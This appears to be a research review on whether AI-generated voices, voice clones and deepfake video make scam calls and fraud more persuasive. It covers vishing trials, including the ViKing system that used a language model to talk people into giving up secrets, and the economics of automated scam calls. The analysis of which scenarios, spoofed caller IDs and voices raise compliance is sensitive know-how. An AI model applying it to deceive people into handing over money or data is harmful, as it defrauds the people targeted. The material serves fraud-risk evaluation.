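The voice phishing study by Heiding and colleagues had 4,100 participants, far more than any of these. Participants correctly identified AI voices 70.3% of the time, but human voices only 24.3% to 45.8% of the time, depending on the condition. The 70.3% figure alone therefore overstates how well they could tell AI voices from human ones.

If everyone who did not answer "human" answered "AI", the false-alarm rate ran from 54.2% to 75.7%. The two ends of the range give:

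d′ = z(0.703) − z(0.542) ≈ 0.53 − 0.11 ≈ 0.43

d′ = z(0.703) − z(0.757) ≈ 0.53 − 0.70 ≈ −0.16

Listeners had slight skill at telling AI voices from human ones at the upper end of the range and none at the lower end, where they called human voices AI a little more often than they did AI voices. Their bias towards answering "AI" is much clearer, with c between −0.3 and −0.6. The calculation is rough because it compares one pooled hit rate with human voices from several scenarios, and any "unsure" answers would lower the false-alarm rate and raise d′. Even so, the 70.3% mostly reflects a general suspicion of callers. People who often used AI were no better at identifying AI voices than people who never used it.

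Some of that suspicion probably came from the caller's story. Participants rated callers as less human-like in scam scenarios than in neutral ones, so their ratings partly reflected how honest the call seemed.

In *Eroding Trust in Real Speech*, Müller and Choong (2026) compared 1,768 recent players of an online game with 472 players of a 2021 version. Accuracy on fake clips barely changed, from 72.9% to 71.2%, but accuracy on real clips fell from 72.7% to 64.1%. They conclude that people are no worse at hearing the signs of synthetic speech but have become more distrustful of real speech.

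Signal detection theory supports only part of that conclusion. Players had become worse at telling real voices from fakes (d′ fell from about 1.2 to 0.9), as well as slightly more inclined to say "fake". Greater suspicion alone would have led them to catch more fakes as well as reject more real voices, but they caught slightly fewer fakes. The newer game also included 138 speech systems instead of 13, many of them more modern.

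Better fakes can also make listeners more likely to mistake real voices for AI. Lavan and colleagues played the same 40 human recordings to two groups. Listeners called these recordings human 81% of the time when the other voices were stock AI voices, but only 62% when the others were clones. Part of the fall that Müller and Choong observed may therefore come from the game itself, so the fall is weak evidence that people have become more wary of their own phone calls.

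| Study | AI voices called AI | Human voices called AI | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barrington and colleagues, clones | 61% | 33% | 0.7 |
| Lavan and colleagues, stock voices | 59% | 19% | 1.3 |
| Lavan and colleagues, clones | 42% | 38% | 0.1 |
| Müller and Choong, 2021 players | 73% | 27% | 1.2 |
| Müller and Choong, 2026 players | 71% | 36% | 0.9 |
| Heiding and colleagues, scam calls | 70% | 54–76% | −0.2 to 0.4 |

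The d′ values for Lavan and colleagues are averages over individual listeners, and the others are calculated from group rates. The 2026 players and the people who heard scam calls had almost identical hit rates, yet the players were clearly better at telling the voices apart. Studies therefore need to report how often people called real voices fake, as well as how many fakes they caught.

### Suspecting the voice and complying anyway

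People who recognise a synthetic voice don't necessarily distrust it. One participant in *Can You Tell It's AI?* was certain a voice was AI-generated and assumed the bank was using it for customer service. That answer might count as correct, but it would not protect the listener. Companies use automated voices, and the more of them people deal with, the less reason they have to treat a synthetic voice as a warning.

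Lavan and colleagues found a similar gap between how well listeners recognised AI voices and how much they trusted them. Before telling listeners that any of the voices were artificial, they asked how trustworthy each one sounded on a scale from 0 to 100. The stock AI voices, which the same listeners could later pick out fairly well, averaged 57.9, and the human voices averaged 53.8.

People may also comply while suspecting a scam. For the 2019 paper *Users Really Do Answer Telephone Scams*, researchers made scam calls to 3,000 people at a university without warning them. According to Bhatti and colleagues, people in that study often went along despite expressing suspicion. In the 4,100-person study, the strongest predictor of compliance was how persuasive the caller seemed, regardless of whether participants thought the caller was a human or an AI.

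Conversely, people sometimes refuse a caller's request even when they find nothing wrong with the voice. In *An Analysis of the Impact of Psychological Factors and Techniques* (2026), voice phishing succeeded 6.6% of the time, compared with 48.3% for phishing emails. The most common reason for refusing was scepticism or distrust, which the paper links to people's growing exposure to scam calls. Someone who distrusts every unexpected call from a bank can avoid being scammed even if they are very bad at recognising synthetic speech.

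A low d′ doesn't prove that a synthetic voice affects people the same way a human one would, either. Erscoi and Kinnunen (2026), in *I Hear, Therefore I Trust*, asked 47 people to mark the parts of recordings they suspected were synthetic. The listeners detected fully synthetic speech at below-chance rates, yet they rated real and synthetic speech differently on qualities such as expressiveness and clarity. *Short-Term Perceptual Training Modulates Neural Responses to Deepfake Speech* reports that brief training changed listeners' brain responses to AI voices without improving their answers. A target might feel uneasy about a voice and hang up without concluding that it was fake.

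### When belief in the voice is necessary

The case for taking recognition seriously is much stronger when the caller impersonates a relative. A mother who is sure the caller is not her daughter has little reason to send the money. This kind of fraud may only work if the victim believes the caller is who they claim to be. If so, measuring that belief can put an upper limit on how much a cloned voice could add to the fraud's success.

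Suppose a share b of targets believe that the caller is the person they claim to be. Let p₁ be the compliance rate among targets who believe it and p₀ the rate among those who do not. The overall compliance rate is

p = b × p₁ + (1 − b) × p₀

If the clone affects compliance only by changing what people believe, its uplift over another voice is

U = (b(clone) − b(other voice)) × (p₁ − p₀)

Suppose, using invented numbers, that 80% of parents believe the caller when the voice is a clone and 30% do when a stranger's voice tells the same story. If 20% of believers pay (p₁) and 2% of the others do (p₀), then U = 0.50 × 0.18 = 0.09, or nine percentage points. Because p₁ − p₀ cannot exceed 1, U cannot exceed the gain in belief, which here is 50 points. If the clone convinced no more parents than the stranger's voice did, it would not increase payments by this route.

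A scam call from a supposed bank depends on the victim believing that the caller works for the bank. A synthetic voice that passes as human may hardly change that belief, in which case U is close to zero however badly people do at recognising synthetic voices. The identity test by Barrington and colleagues is therefore the recognition result closest to fraud. In that test, the median listener accepted a clone as the same person 83% of the time and a similar-sounding stranger 11% of the time. Taken at face value, the gap would put the ceiling at about 72 percentage points.

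The ceiling is probably much lower in practice, because fraudsters have other ways to make a false identity convincing. *When Your Clone Calls* (Šlerka, 2026) describes a call to an American woman, Sharon Brightwell, whose phone displayed her daughter's number before she heard what sounded like her daughter's voice. In the 2019 university trial, a faked caller ID significantly increased the chance that people would reveal their Social Security number. When the number and the story already persuade most targets, a cloned voice can add fewer victims. If the number and story convince 70% of parents without a clone, the uplift in the invented example falls from nine percentage points to (0.80 − 0.70) × 0.18, or 1.8 points.

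The limit also assumes that the voice works only by making people believe the caller. A daughter's voice in tears might make a parent who already believes the story more likely to pay, which would raise p₁. Researchers also cannot simply take p₁ and p₀ from a survey that compares people who believed the caller with people who did not, because the believers may be more trusting in general, and some would have paid whoever was calling. To estimate the effect of belief, researchers would have to assign the voice at random and record both whether each target believed the caller and what they did.

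## Do synthetic and cloned voices make people comply with scam calls more often?

A few trials have measured whether people do what an artificial caller asks, not just whether they recognize the voice as artificial, and many people do comply. In one trial, an AI system persuaded 46 of the first 60 participants to reveal a secret. But no published trial appears to have shown that a synthetic or cloned voice makes people comply more often than a human caller telling the same story.

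### One recorded call each for 4,100 people

The largest trial is the voice phishing study that Heiding and colleagues published in July 2026. They recruited 4,100 people to represent adult internet users in the United States and randomly assigned each to one of 37 conditions. Each participant heard one recording or read one transcript, then rated the caller's persuasiveness, trustworthiness, human-likeness and sentiment. People who got a scam call also said whether they would do what the caller asked. Because each person judged only one call, their response couldn't be influenced by an earlier one, but this design left only about 110 people per condition.

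The scam calls followed five scenarios. In two, the caller offered help with a MasterCard or Gmail account, and in a third the caller asked for a donation. The other two exploited family ties. One involved the police and a grandmother, and in the other a cloned voice played a sister in distress. The AI voices came from Meta's Llama Full Duplex, Google's Gemini, OpenAI's Advanced Voice Mode, Sesame, Play.AI and ElevenLabs. The study compared them with human recordings and written transcripts, and some participants heard neutral calls with no scam.

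Across the AI scam calls, 16.5% of participants said they would comply or were unsure. The figure was highest, at 36.1%, for the call that used a clone of a sister's voice. Heiding and colleagues describe these participants as people who "would or might" comply, so the 36.1% is not the share who would have paid.

Counting "unsure" as compliance can also hide a difference between voices. Suppose a human voice and an AI voice both score 20%, but the human voice gets 12% "yes" and 8% "unsure" while the AI voice gets 8% "yes" and 12% "unsure". The human voice got 50% more people to say yes, which the combined rate doesn't show. An unsure listener might give in under more pressure or might hang up and call the bank, so it isn't clear whether to count them as compliant.

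The scenario made a large difference to compliance. Compared with the MasterCard call, the odds of complying were about 3 times as high for the donation request, 3.1 times as high for the police-and-grandmother call and 5.33 times as high for the call in a sister's cloned voice. The odds for the Gmail call did not differ significantly from those for the MasterCard call.

These ratios can be converted to approximate rates, assuming they compare the scenarios directly, without adjustment for other variables. The sister's 36.1% corresponds to odds of 0.361 / 0.639 ≈ 0.565. Dividing by 5.33 gives odds of 0.106 for the MasterCard call, or a rate of just under 10%. Multiplying 0.106 by 3 gives odds of 0.318 for the donation request, or a rate of about 24%. The rate for the police-and-grandmother call is about 25%.

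The MasterCard, Gmail and donation calls all used the same five AI voice systems, so the choice of system cannot explain the difference between 10% and 24% compliance. But the callers asked for different things, and someone who would give a little money to a stranger's cause might never read out a card number. A higher compliance rate does not necessarily mean a more damaging fraud.

### The same story in a human voice

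Compliance with a human voice was 32.6% in the donation scenario and 24.1% in the police-and-grandmother scenario. It was higher with the cloned sister's voice, at 36.1%, but the story was also different, so the increase can't be attributed to the voice alone.

In the donation scenario, the rate was 32.6% for the human voice and about 24% for the AI voice, which would make U about −8 percentage points. In the police-and-grandmother call, the AI voice's converted rate of 25% is almost the same as the human voice's. Both estimates are uncertain because the odds ratios may pool human and AI versions of a call, which would hide part of any difference between them, and because so few people heard each recording that chance could produce an eight-point gap.

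Averaging over several systems can also hide a good one. Heiding and colleagues report that Sesame and ElevenLabs matched humans in many comparisons and sometimes did better. In the neutral calls, listeners rated Sesame and an ElevenLabs clone about as human-like as a real person, but these ratings don't measure how often people comply. When researchers compare several models across several scenarios and scales, a few results above the human level will probably occur by chance, even if every model is only as good as a person.

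Four of the paper's eight authors worked at Meta, which made Llama, one of the tested systems. But listeners rated Llama significantly less human-like than Sesame.

Participants gave scam calls lower ratings than neutral calls whether they heard the call or read the transcript, so the content must account for much of their suspicion. The voice may have added to it. In 12 interviews that accompanied the survey, several people told Heiding and colleagues that the AI voices made them more suspicious than the same conversation in writing. If that is common, a fraudster could lose some targets by switching from text messages to AI calls, even if others find a voice harder to ignore.

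### A stranger playing your sister

In the cloned-sister call, participants were randomly assigned a prepared recording of a stranger's voice and had to imagine that it was their sister's. They couldn't compare the clone with her real voice, so to them it was just another fluent synthetic voice. This limits what the result shows about voice cloning, although it is the result most likely to be quoted as evidence on the subject.

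The 36.1% therefore reflects how people expect to respond to a relative in trouble more than it reflects what cloning adds. A human actor reading the same lines might have been as persuasive, and the human rates of 24.1% and 32.6% were measured with different stories.

Only *You Creep! It Really Worked!* appears to have cloned the voices of people's own relatives and friends. The researchers looked for themes in what the seven pairs said about the experience and did not estimate a compliance rate. Both the people who took the calls and those who lent their voices thought the scam would work particularly well in a family emergency. The only immediate defence they could see was a code word agreed in advance. This matters for a larger trial because families that already have a code word should be less vulnerable to a clone, however good it is.

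### What predicted compliance

Persuasiveness was the strongest predictor of compliance, and Heiding and colleagues conclude from this that a scam's content and delivery matter more than a perfectly realistic voice. They may be right, but the finding is weaker evidence for that conclusion than it seems.

The researchers randomised which call each person received but could not randomise how persuasive that person found it. Someone who has decided to comply will naturally rate the caller as persuasive, and a trusting person may give high ratings and agree to requests whatever they hear. Either tendency would produce a strong correlation between ratings and compliance even if making a caller more persuasive changed nobody's decision.

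Realism may still matter, even though human-likeness had a weaker link with compliance. All four ratings tended to rise and fall together, and a human-sounding voice might increase compliance by making the caller more persuasive. In that case, a statistical model that includes persuasiveness would show little separate effect of human-likeness, even though the voice had caused the increase. The randomised comparison between voices reading the same script avoids this problem, so it is better evidence of whether realism matters.

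### Live calls to people playing a secretary

In *Sounds Vishy* (2025), Figueiredo, Carvalho and colleagues tested ViKing, an automated system that, unlike a recording, could answer questions and respond to a refusal. It transcribed what the other person said, used a language model to compose a reply and spoke the reply in a stock synthetic voice, so the trial involved no cloning. The researchers first described ViKing in *On the Feasibility of Fully AI-automated Vishing Attacks* (2024). Its language model, GPT-4 Turbo, dates from 2023, and newer systems can process speech directly.

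The 240 participants came from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Each played a secretary at an invented company and had a page of invented information, some of it public and some sensitive. They received three calls in random order, without knowing that the callers were AI. Two of the calls were harmless. In the other, ViKing tried to obtain the chief executive's direct phone number or the secretary's password or Social Security number.

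The researchers read the transcripts and counted 124 people (52%) who had disclosed the secret. They ran the trial in four waves of 60 people, with stronger warnings each time:

| Instructions to the "secretary" | Disclosed the secret |
|---|---|
| Be professional | 46 of 60 (77%) |
| Do not give confidential information to unknown callers | 35 of 60 (58%) |
| The same, with examples of confidential information | 23 of 60 (38%) |
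| The same, plus a video saying that phone fraudsters had targeted the company | 20 of 60 (33%) |

The 77% is a poor guide to how office workers would behave, because nobody had told the first group to keep anything secret and a helpful secretary might reasonably pass on a phone number. The rate fell by 44 points with the strongest warning, which suggests that many people in the first group were trying to do the job as described. The waves ran one after another, so some of the fall could reflect differences between the people who signed up at different times, but the warnings are a much more likely explanation for a drop that large. Even with the strongest warning, a third of people gave the secret away.

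The researchers' selection of participants probably raised these rates a little. They excluded 20 people who let a call go to an answering machine and 11 who did not finish the calls or the forms. In real life, a target who doesn't pick up has escaped the fraud. If none of those 31 people disclosed anything, including them would lower the overall rate from 52% to about 46%. But 48 of the 116 people who kept the secret had put the caller off rather than refused, for example by suggesting an email to the company. A persistent fraudster could have followed up, whereas ViKing hung up.

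ViKing succeeded despite obvious flaws. About three-quarters of participants noticed delays in the conversation, and some complained that it interrupted them. After learning that the caller was an AI, 82% said they had suspected it immediately or within a few exchanges. Since 52% disclosed the secret, at least a third of participants must have done so despite suspecting an AI. Hindsight may have inflated the 82%, but the overlap fits the earlier evidence that suspecting a machine often doesn't stop people from complying.

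People who disclosed the secret also tended to rate the voice as more realistic, and Figueiredo and colleagues conclude that better voices would make such attacks more successful. But participants rated the voice after the call, so this correlation has the same weakness as the one between persuasiveness and compliance.

### Twenty calls from a professional

The four waves show that an automated system can carry out a fraudulent call from beginning to end, which was an open question when the researchers built ViKing. Because the waves had no human callers, they cannot show whether people comply with such a system more often than with a person.

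Figueiredo and colleagues did add a small comparison, hiring a professional ethical hacker, who tests organisations' defences by attacking them. The hacker requested the Social Security number from 20 new participants who had received the strongest warning. Ten of them gave it (50%), compared with eight of the 20 (40%) who had faced the same request from ViKing. U is therefore −10 points, but with so few people the data are compatible with ViKing being anything from about 40 points worse than the hacker to about 20 points better.

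The researchers found no significant difference and suggest that ViKing can perform comparably to a professional, but the result is too imprecise to support that. The comparison also replaces the whole caller, including the choice of words, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the voice. It relied on one hacker, who might be unusually good or bad at this kind of call. The hacker recorded whether each of their own calls had succeeded, while the researchers judged ViKing's calls from transcripts.

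A professional is a demanding baseline. If ordinary fraudsters are less skilled than the hacker, ViKing could match or beat them and still do worse than a professional.

### The same words to unsuspecting staff

*Users Really Do Answer Telephone Scams* reports the oldest and cleanest comparison between a synthetic and a human voice. Researchers randomly divided 3,000 Arizona State University staff into ten groups of 300 and called their work phones in March 2017. Each group received a different recorded message or caller ID.

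Two of the groups heard the same threat of a tax lawsuit, in a male American voice, from a Washington area code. One group heard a synthetic voice and the other a recording of a person. The message asked listeners to enter the last four digits of their Social Security number, and the system recorded only whether they pressed any digits. Six people pressed digits after the synthetic voice and eight after the human one.

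Some of them may have typed false digits, so the researchers removed anyone who then said in a short survey that the call hadn't convinced them. This left two people "possibly tricked" by the synthetic voice (0.7%) and six by the human voice (2.0%), so U was −1.3 points. The difference was not statistically significant, and half of it comes from the adjustment, which removed four people from the synthetic group and two from the human group.

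Another group of 300 people heard the same threat in a female synthetic voice, and ten were possibly tricked. That is more than for the human recording, so whether U is positive or negative could depend on which synthetic voice is used. However, the difference between the male and female voices was not significant after the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons.

As in the survey of 4,100 people, the story had a larger effect than the voice. With the same male synthetic voice and a local area code, the tax threat possibly tricked six people, and a warning from an invented university department about withheld pay possibly tricked 21. When the phone also displayed the department's name, the number rose to 31, although that increase could be due to chance.

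All these rates are low partly because they are shares of the numbers dialled, and most calls reached an answering machine. The rate among people who listened must have been much higher. Speech synthesis has also improved enormously since 2017, so the result is of little use for predicting how a current voice would perform. The method is still useful because it combined random assignment, identical wording and targets who suspected nothing. A test of a new voice model needs all three, and neither of the later trials had them all.

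### What it would mean to match a human

The direct comparisons with a human caller are few:

| Call | AI or synthetic voice | Human voice | U in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded tax threat, unsuspecting staff | 0.7% | 2.0% | −1.3 |
| Recorded donation request, survey | about 24% | 32.6% | about −8 |
| Recorded police-and-grandmother call, survey | about 25% | 24.1% | about +1 |
| Live request for an identity number, role-play | 40% | 50% | −10 |

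Together, these trials provide no evidence that an artificial voice persuades more people than a human one, but they used older tools and are too imprecise to rule out a modest advantage. No published trial appears to have compared a 2026 voice model with human callers in live conversation. A developer releasing such a model could not rely on these results to show that it would not make scam calls more persuasive.

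Heiding and colleagues think AI callers would be dangerous enough even if they were only about as persuasive as people. They think the main risk today comes from the economics of automation rather than "superhuman" persuasion, though they don't rule out such persuasion in future systems. They estimate that some AI systems could make a profit where human callers on American wages would lose money.

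A hypothetical human fraudster who speaks to 50 people a day and persuades 6% of them has three victims. An automated system that speaks to 1,000 people a day and persuades 5% has 50, even though U is −1 point. The ViKing trial gives a small illustration of this difference in volume. Its system made 720 calls, while the human comparison involved only 60, because the researchers judged that coordinating hundreds of human calls with the participants would be too difficult.

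The more reassuring interpretation is that a machine caller is no more dangerous than a human fraudster. A compliance rate of 36% would still be alarming, but it would not be evidence that AI has made scams more convincing, and the data would not support warnings that cloned voices are irresistible.

Both interpretations can be correct, because one concerns the number of calls and the other what happens during each call. The trials support the second more directly because they measure compliance per person. The increase in call volume has to be inferred from costs and from assumptions about how many more people fraudsters could reach. If phone companies block most of the extra calls, or if fraud gangs already have all the cheap labour they can use, automation will add fewer victims than the invented example suggests.

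Fraudsters could also automate their calls long before conversational AI, by playing recorded messages like the ones in the 2017 trial. Compared with those recordings, an AI caller that is only as persuasive as a person could increase both compliance per call and the number of conversations. None of these trials compared a live AI caller with a recorded message.

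## What have trials shown about generated video?

There is less evidence on generated video than on generated voices. Researchers have tested whether people recognise generated video and how much they trust speakers in processed video. In one experiment, people invested simulated money after seeing advertisements that included a generated clip. But no published trial appears to have measured how much generated video raises the compliance rate when the rest of the lure stays the same.

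Fraudsters use generated video in three main ways, and each needs a different trial. A recorded advertisement shows a fake version of a public figure recommending an investment to thousands of strangers. A short personal clip supports a story, such as a greeting that an online partner sends to prove that they exist. Live face replacement lets a fraudster talk to the target on a video call while showing someone else's face.

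| Use | Closest evidence so far | Comparison still missing |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded advertisement | Recognition of clips; simulated investments, with video mixed in with other changes | The same endorsement as generated video and as text with a photograph |
| Short personal clip | Recognition of clips; trust and compliance in text chats without video | The same conversation with and without the clip |
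| Live face replacement | Trust in recorded speakers with retouched faces or avatars | The same caller and voice with a generated face and with the camera off |

### Recognition depends on the generator

In *Synthetic Realities* (2026), 87 people judged 18 real and 18 generated clips of historical scenes, film and media content, and nature. They called 79% of the clips generated from a still image fake, but only 43% of those generated from a text description. They also called 36% of the real clips fake, so they could barely tell the text-generated clips from real footage (d′ ≈ 0.2).

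How often people recognise generated video also depends on the model. In *Can We Defend Against AI-Generated Video Attacks on Real-World Crisis Events?* (2026), 20 reviewers recognised 69% of clips from open-source models as generated, 53% of clips from closed models, and 41% of clips from one closed model, Seedance 2.0. As with voice systems, an average over many generators can hide how convincing the best ones are.

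Results from older clips are more encouraging, but they are a poor guide to current models. In *Is this real?*, 1,901 students rated faces in 70 videos from a dataset built for a 2020 detection contest. The students outperformed the detection algorithms, according to Science News.

The voice in a fake video can also affect whether people recognize the video as fake. In one experiment in *Human detection of political speech deepfakes across transcripts, audio, and video*, participants identified 83% of fake videos of presidents when a voice actor supplied the speech, and 72% when text-to-speech software did. A trial that changes the picture and the voice together can't show which of them people believed.

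A fake video may influence viewers even when they know it is fake. *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings* reports that fake videos affected viewers' judgments of whether a man was guilty of a crime, even after the viewers had been warned. Viewers risk nothing by misjudging a stranger's guilt, so the effect may be weaker when their own money is at stake.

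### Simulated money and fake endorsements

The Ontario Securities Commission, the Canadian province's investment regulator, came closest to measuring compliance in a trial with the Behavioural Insights Team, a consultancy (*Artificial Intelligence and Retail Investor Scams*, 2024). They gave 2,010 Canadian adults $10,000 each in simulated money to divide among six investments advertised on an imitation social media feed. Three advertisements were modelled on legitimate offers and three were fraudulent. Participants had to invest the whole sum, and part of their real payment depended on how their choices performed over 12 simulated months.

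The comparator was a group of 480 people who saw conventional scams, complete with grammar and formatting errors. Another 530 people saw "AI-enhanced" versions, and the remaining participants saw the enhanced versions with one of two kinds of warning. The enhancement was different for each advertisement:

- For a fund, an AI tool corrected the errors and made the text more persuasive.
- For a trading service, the new post promised high returns from an AI algorithm.
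- For a cryptocurrency, an AI tool generated a video testimonial from a supposed industry expert.

People who saw the conventional scams put an average of $4,361 into them, while those who saw the enhanced versions put in $5,328. The difference of $967 is an increase of 22%, or almost 10% of the $10,000. (One line of the report misprints the increase as 2%.) Based on the spread of the amounts, the 95% confidence interval for the difference is about $640 to $1,290, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

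The materials included generated video, but the experiment can't separate its effect from those of grammar, style and sales pitch, which also differed between the two groups' feeds. The video might account for most of the $967 or none of it. The trading post is especially hard to interpret because it used AI as a selling point, which a fraudster could do without using any AI.

Participants had to invest all the money, which also makes the amounts hard to interpret. Someone who found no advertisement persuasive and split the money evenly among the six would have put $5,000 into fraud. People who saw the conventional scams invested $639 less than that, and people who saw the enhanced ones invested $328 more, so the enhancements may mainly have removed errors that put people off the conventional versions. Because participants could not choose to keep all their money in the bank, the 22% increase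 is not an estimate of how many more people would become victims.

The OSC suggests that AI could have a much greater impact in real life, where the potential losses are larger. But people might check an offer more carefully when their own savings are at risk, so the trial could either understate or overstate AI's impact.

The researchers decided that it would be inappropriate to test deepfakes. Their "expert" was not a known person, so they did not measure the effect of a trusted public face, which is the distinctive feature of fake endorsements. A trial could test this effect without imitating a real person by inventing a presenter, letting participants get to know them through genuine videos, and then showing a generated video of them, made with the presenter's consent.

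A realistic trial would also have to keep following people after they see the advertisement. The consumer organisation Which? describes a 61-year-old woman who saw fake videos of Keir Starmer, Piers Morgan and the financial journalist Martin Lewis promoting bonds. She entered her contact details, and within days two supposed bond traders phoned her. She eventually lost £2,350. The videos helped the fraudsters get her phone number, but the callers still had to persuade her to pay. Researchers could measure both steps by counting how many people leave their details and how many later agree to pay.

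Police reports may miss the connection between a generated video and a later fraud. By the end of May 2024, Hong Kong police knew of 21 online deepfake clips of officials or celebrities and had received no reports of people defrauded as a direct result, according to the Hong Kong government's *LCQ9*, a written reply to the city's legislature. The clips may have deceived nobody, but a victim who paid after several phone calls might not have mentioned the video that led to the calls.

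### A clip that supports a story

No published trial appears to have tested whether a generated personal clip makes people more likely to comply. Most research on the influence of deepfakes has had other aims. *Can deepfakes manipulate us?*, a review of 22 studies, includes experiments on false memories, trust in news and body image. One of these experiments, by Murphy and Flynn (2021), presented the same kind of misinformation as text, text with a photograph or a deepfake. A fraud trial could use that design to measure whether people comply with a request for money.

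*Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025) offers a suitable setting for testing generated video. Its participants chatted by text for seven days with an AI partner and a human partner, who followed the same instructions, and trusted the AI partner markedly more. The researchers also recorded whether participants agreed to a partner's request to download and try an app.

Researchers could test a clip by having some partners send a short generated greeting midway through the week while others send a photograph or another text message, then comparing how many people in each group download the app. It would also help to ask how much people trusted their partner before the clip arrived, because a video can do little to convince someone who already believes the story, and that person may notice something wrong with the face.

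### Trust in a video call

The closest study to a trial of video calls, *Through the Looking-Glass* (Navajas Fernández, Hancock and Jakesch, 2026), used recordings in two online experiments with 2,000 participants in total. Each participant watched six short videos, styled as video calls, of people telling true or false stories about someone they knew. Some speakers appeared unaltered, some had retouched skin and a virtual background, and others appeared as animated avatars.

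Participants trusted speakers less in the processed videos and were less confident in their own judgments, particularly when some speakers used avatars and others did not. But they were no worse at detecting lies and no more likely to suspect the processed speakers of lying. People may therefore trust a speaker less without rejecting what the speaker tells them, so trust ratings are a doubtful substitute for a compliance rate.

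The study has limited relevance to face replacement, because an avatar is obviously artificial and a fraudster wants the new face to go unnoticed. If viewers don't notice it, the loss of trust may never occur. The speakers also didn't impersonate anyone, talk with the participants or ask for money.

Other research on live face replacement has tested how well software can detect it. *Not All Challenges Are Equal* (2026), for example, used recordings of six volunteers to evaluate automated checks for a swapped face. No published trial appears to have measured whether people comply more often with a caller who uses live face replacement.

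### What the Hong Kong case can show

The 2024 fraud against the engineering firm Arup did not depend on live face replacement either. According to the Hong Kong government, an employee received an email from someone posing as the chief financial officer in Britain, who invited him to a group video meeting about confidential transactions. The police believe the fraudsters generated the meeting in advance from public recordings, so he had no real conversation with anyone in it. They ended the meeting on a pretext and kept sending payment instructions by instant message. The employee made 15 transfers totalling HK$200 million, which Fortune (2024) puts at $25.6 million.

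This case doesn't give a success rate, because only the one success is known and not the number of attempts. The rate would be 50% if the fraudsters tried the same approach on two companies, and 0.05% if they tried it on 2,000. Failed attempts may go unreported, and some targets will never realise they were dealing with a deepfake.

Even within Arup, the number of attempts is unclear. The Standard reports that the fraudsters told other employees to attend the meeting and contacted Hong Kong staff through WhatsApp, email and one-to-one video calls. The police account includes no count of the people who refused or ignored them. Adding more successful frauds wouldn't show how often such attempts fail. In May 2024, a fraudster tricked an employee of another multinational company into transferring money after a video call of nearly 30 minutes, but that case has no count of failures either.

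Some evidence suggests that the meeting mattered. *Social Engineering with AI* (2025) reports that the employee suspected the email was phishing but dropped his doubts after the video call, where he recognised his colleagues' voices. However, an audio conference with the same cloned voices might have reassured him just as well, so the case can't establish that video was necessary. To isolate the effect of video, researchers would have to send similar employees the same email and randomly assign them to a meeting with or without video.

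*Social Engineering with AI* modelled its experiments on the case but tested an email, a voice call and a chatbot. It left out video and considered targets' reactions only in theory.

### Why video is harder to test than voice

In a fake meeting with several people on screen, colleagues who nod along may make a request seem normal, but each extra face gives the target another chance to notice a mistake. *Seeing Through Deepfakes* (2025) found that people looking for fakes in scenes with several faces used clues such as mismatched appearance and inconsistent gaze. Researchers therefore need to vary the number of people separately from whether their faces are generated. Otherwise, when they compare a fake group meeting with an ordinary phone call, they could attribute the effect of being outnumbered to the video.

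A trial that plays recorded video may exaggerate how convincing a generated face is, because participants cannot test the caller. The Hong Kong government advises people to ask a caller to turn their head, and to test them with questions. A live trial would allow these checks, but it has the same matching problems as a live voice call, including any delay that the face replacement adds.

Connection quality could help or hinder a fraudster. In the first of three experiments in *Is Seeing Believing?* (Wegmann, Stevnsborg and colleagues, 2026), 333 people watched a two-minute science video, either in its original form or with a ghostly double image. The double image made the message less credible, even though the researchers had added it without AI. In another of the experiments, visible flaws in a deepfake also reduced credibility. The researchers made that deepfake with 2023 tools from a face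 only 256 pixels wide, so a current model might do better.

On a video call, however, people expect some blurring and freezing. A bad connection could hide the flaws in a generated face or give the target an innocent explanation for them. Researchers should give the real and generated video the same resolution and interruptions, and ideally test both kinds of video over good and bad connections.

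The messages before the meeting matter because they determine who attends it. In an invented example, researchers invite 1,000 people to a video call and tell another 1,000 to expect a phone call. In the first group, 20% join the video call and 30% of those agree to pay, which makes 60 victims. In the second group, 40% answer the phone and 20% of those agree to pay, which makes 80.

Compliance is ten percentage points higher with video among people who took part in a call, but two points lower among everyone contacted. The ten-point gap might not come from the picture, since people who accept an unexpected video call may be more trusting than people who answer the phone. Researchers could isolate the effect of the picture by waiting until people have joined and then randomly deciding whether the caller's camera is on. To find whether a fraudster would gain by switching from phone calls to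 video, they would have to randomise before sending the invitations and count everyone they contacted.

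## How many people and how many lures does an estimate of uplift need?

A compliance rate from a trial is an estimate, because a different set of volunteers would have produced a somewhat different rate. In the invented voice-message trial, 20% of 200 people complied with the synthetic voice and 15% of another 200 with the human one, so U was five percentage points. Repeating the trial with the same two voices and 400 new people might give a gap of nine points or no gap.

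The standard error measures how far such results typically scatter around the true value. For the difference between two compliance rates, p₁ among n₁ people and p₂ among n₂ people, it is

SE = √[p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂]

In the invented trial, the standard error is √[(0.15 × 0.85)/200 + (0.20 × 0.80)/200] ≈ 0.038, or 3.8 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate, here from about −2 to +12 points. If researchers ran the trial many times and calculated an interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true uplift. This interval includes zero, so the result is not statistically significant at the conventional 5% level. The result is compatible with the synthetic voice adding about 12 victims per 100 people contacted, or with it reducing the number by about two.

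The interval narrows with the square root of the number of participants, so halving its width takes four times as many people. The formula also fails when hardly anyone complies. If none of n people comply, it gives a standard error of zero, even though the true rate may be higher than zero. A better rule puts the upper limit for the true rate at about 3/n. In Heiding and Lermen's trial with older volunteers, none of the 33 emails written by OpenAI's GPT drew a click. If the emails are treated as independent attempts, that result is compatible with a true click rate as high as 9%, twice the average for all the emails in that trial.

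### How many people does a small effect need?

If the true uplift were five points, a trial the size of the invented one would have only about a one in four chance of a significant result. Researchers usually aim for a chance, or statistical power, of 80%. For a result to be significant, the observed difference must be at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. In 80% of trials, the observed difference will be no more than 0.84 standard errors below the true one. The true difference therefore has to be 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.8 standard errors. Squaring 2.8 gives 7.84, and solving for the number of people in each group gives

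n ≈ 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

To detect a rise in compliance from 10% to 15%, researchers need 7.84 × (0.09 + 0.1275) / 0.05² ≈ 680 people per group. For a rise from 2% to 3%, they need 7.84 × (0.0196 + 0.0291) / 0.01² ≈ 3,800. The number of victims grows by half in both cases, but the second rise takes more than five times as many people to detect. Trials on unsuspecting people tend to have low compliance rates, so they need the largest samples. The 2017 university trial had 300 people per group, which would give it about a 12% chance of detecting a rise from 2% to 3%.

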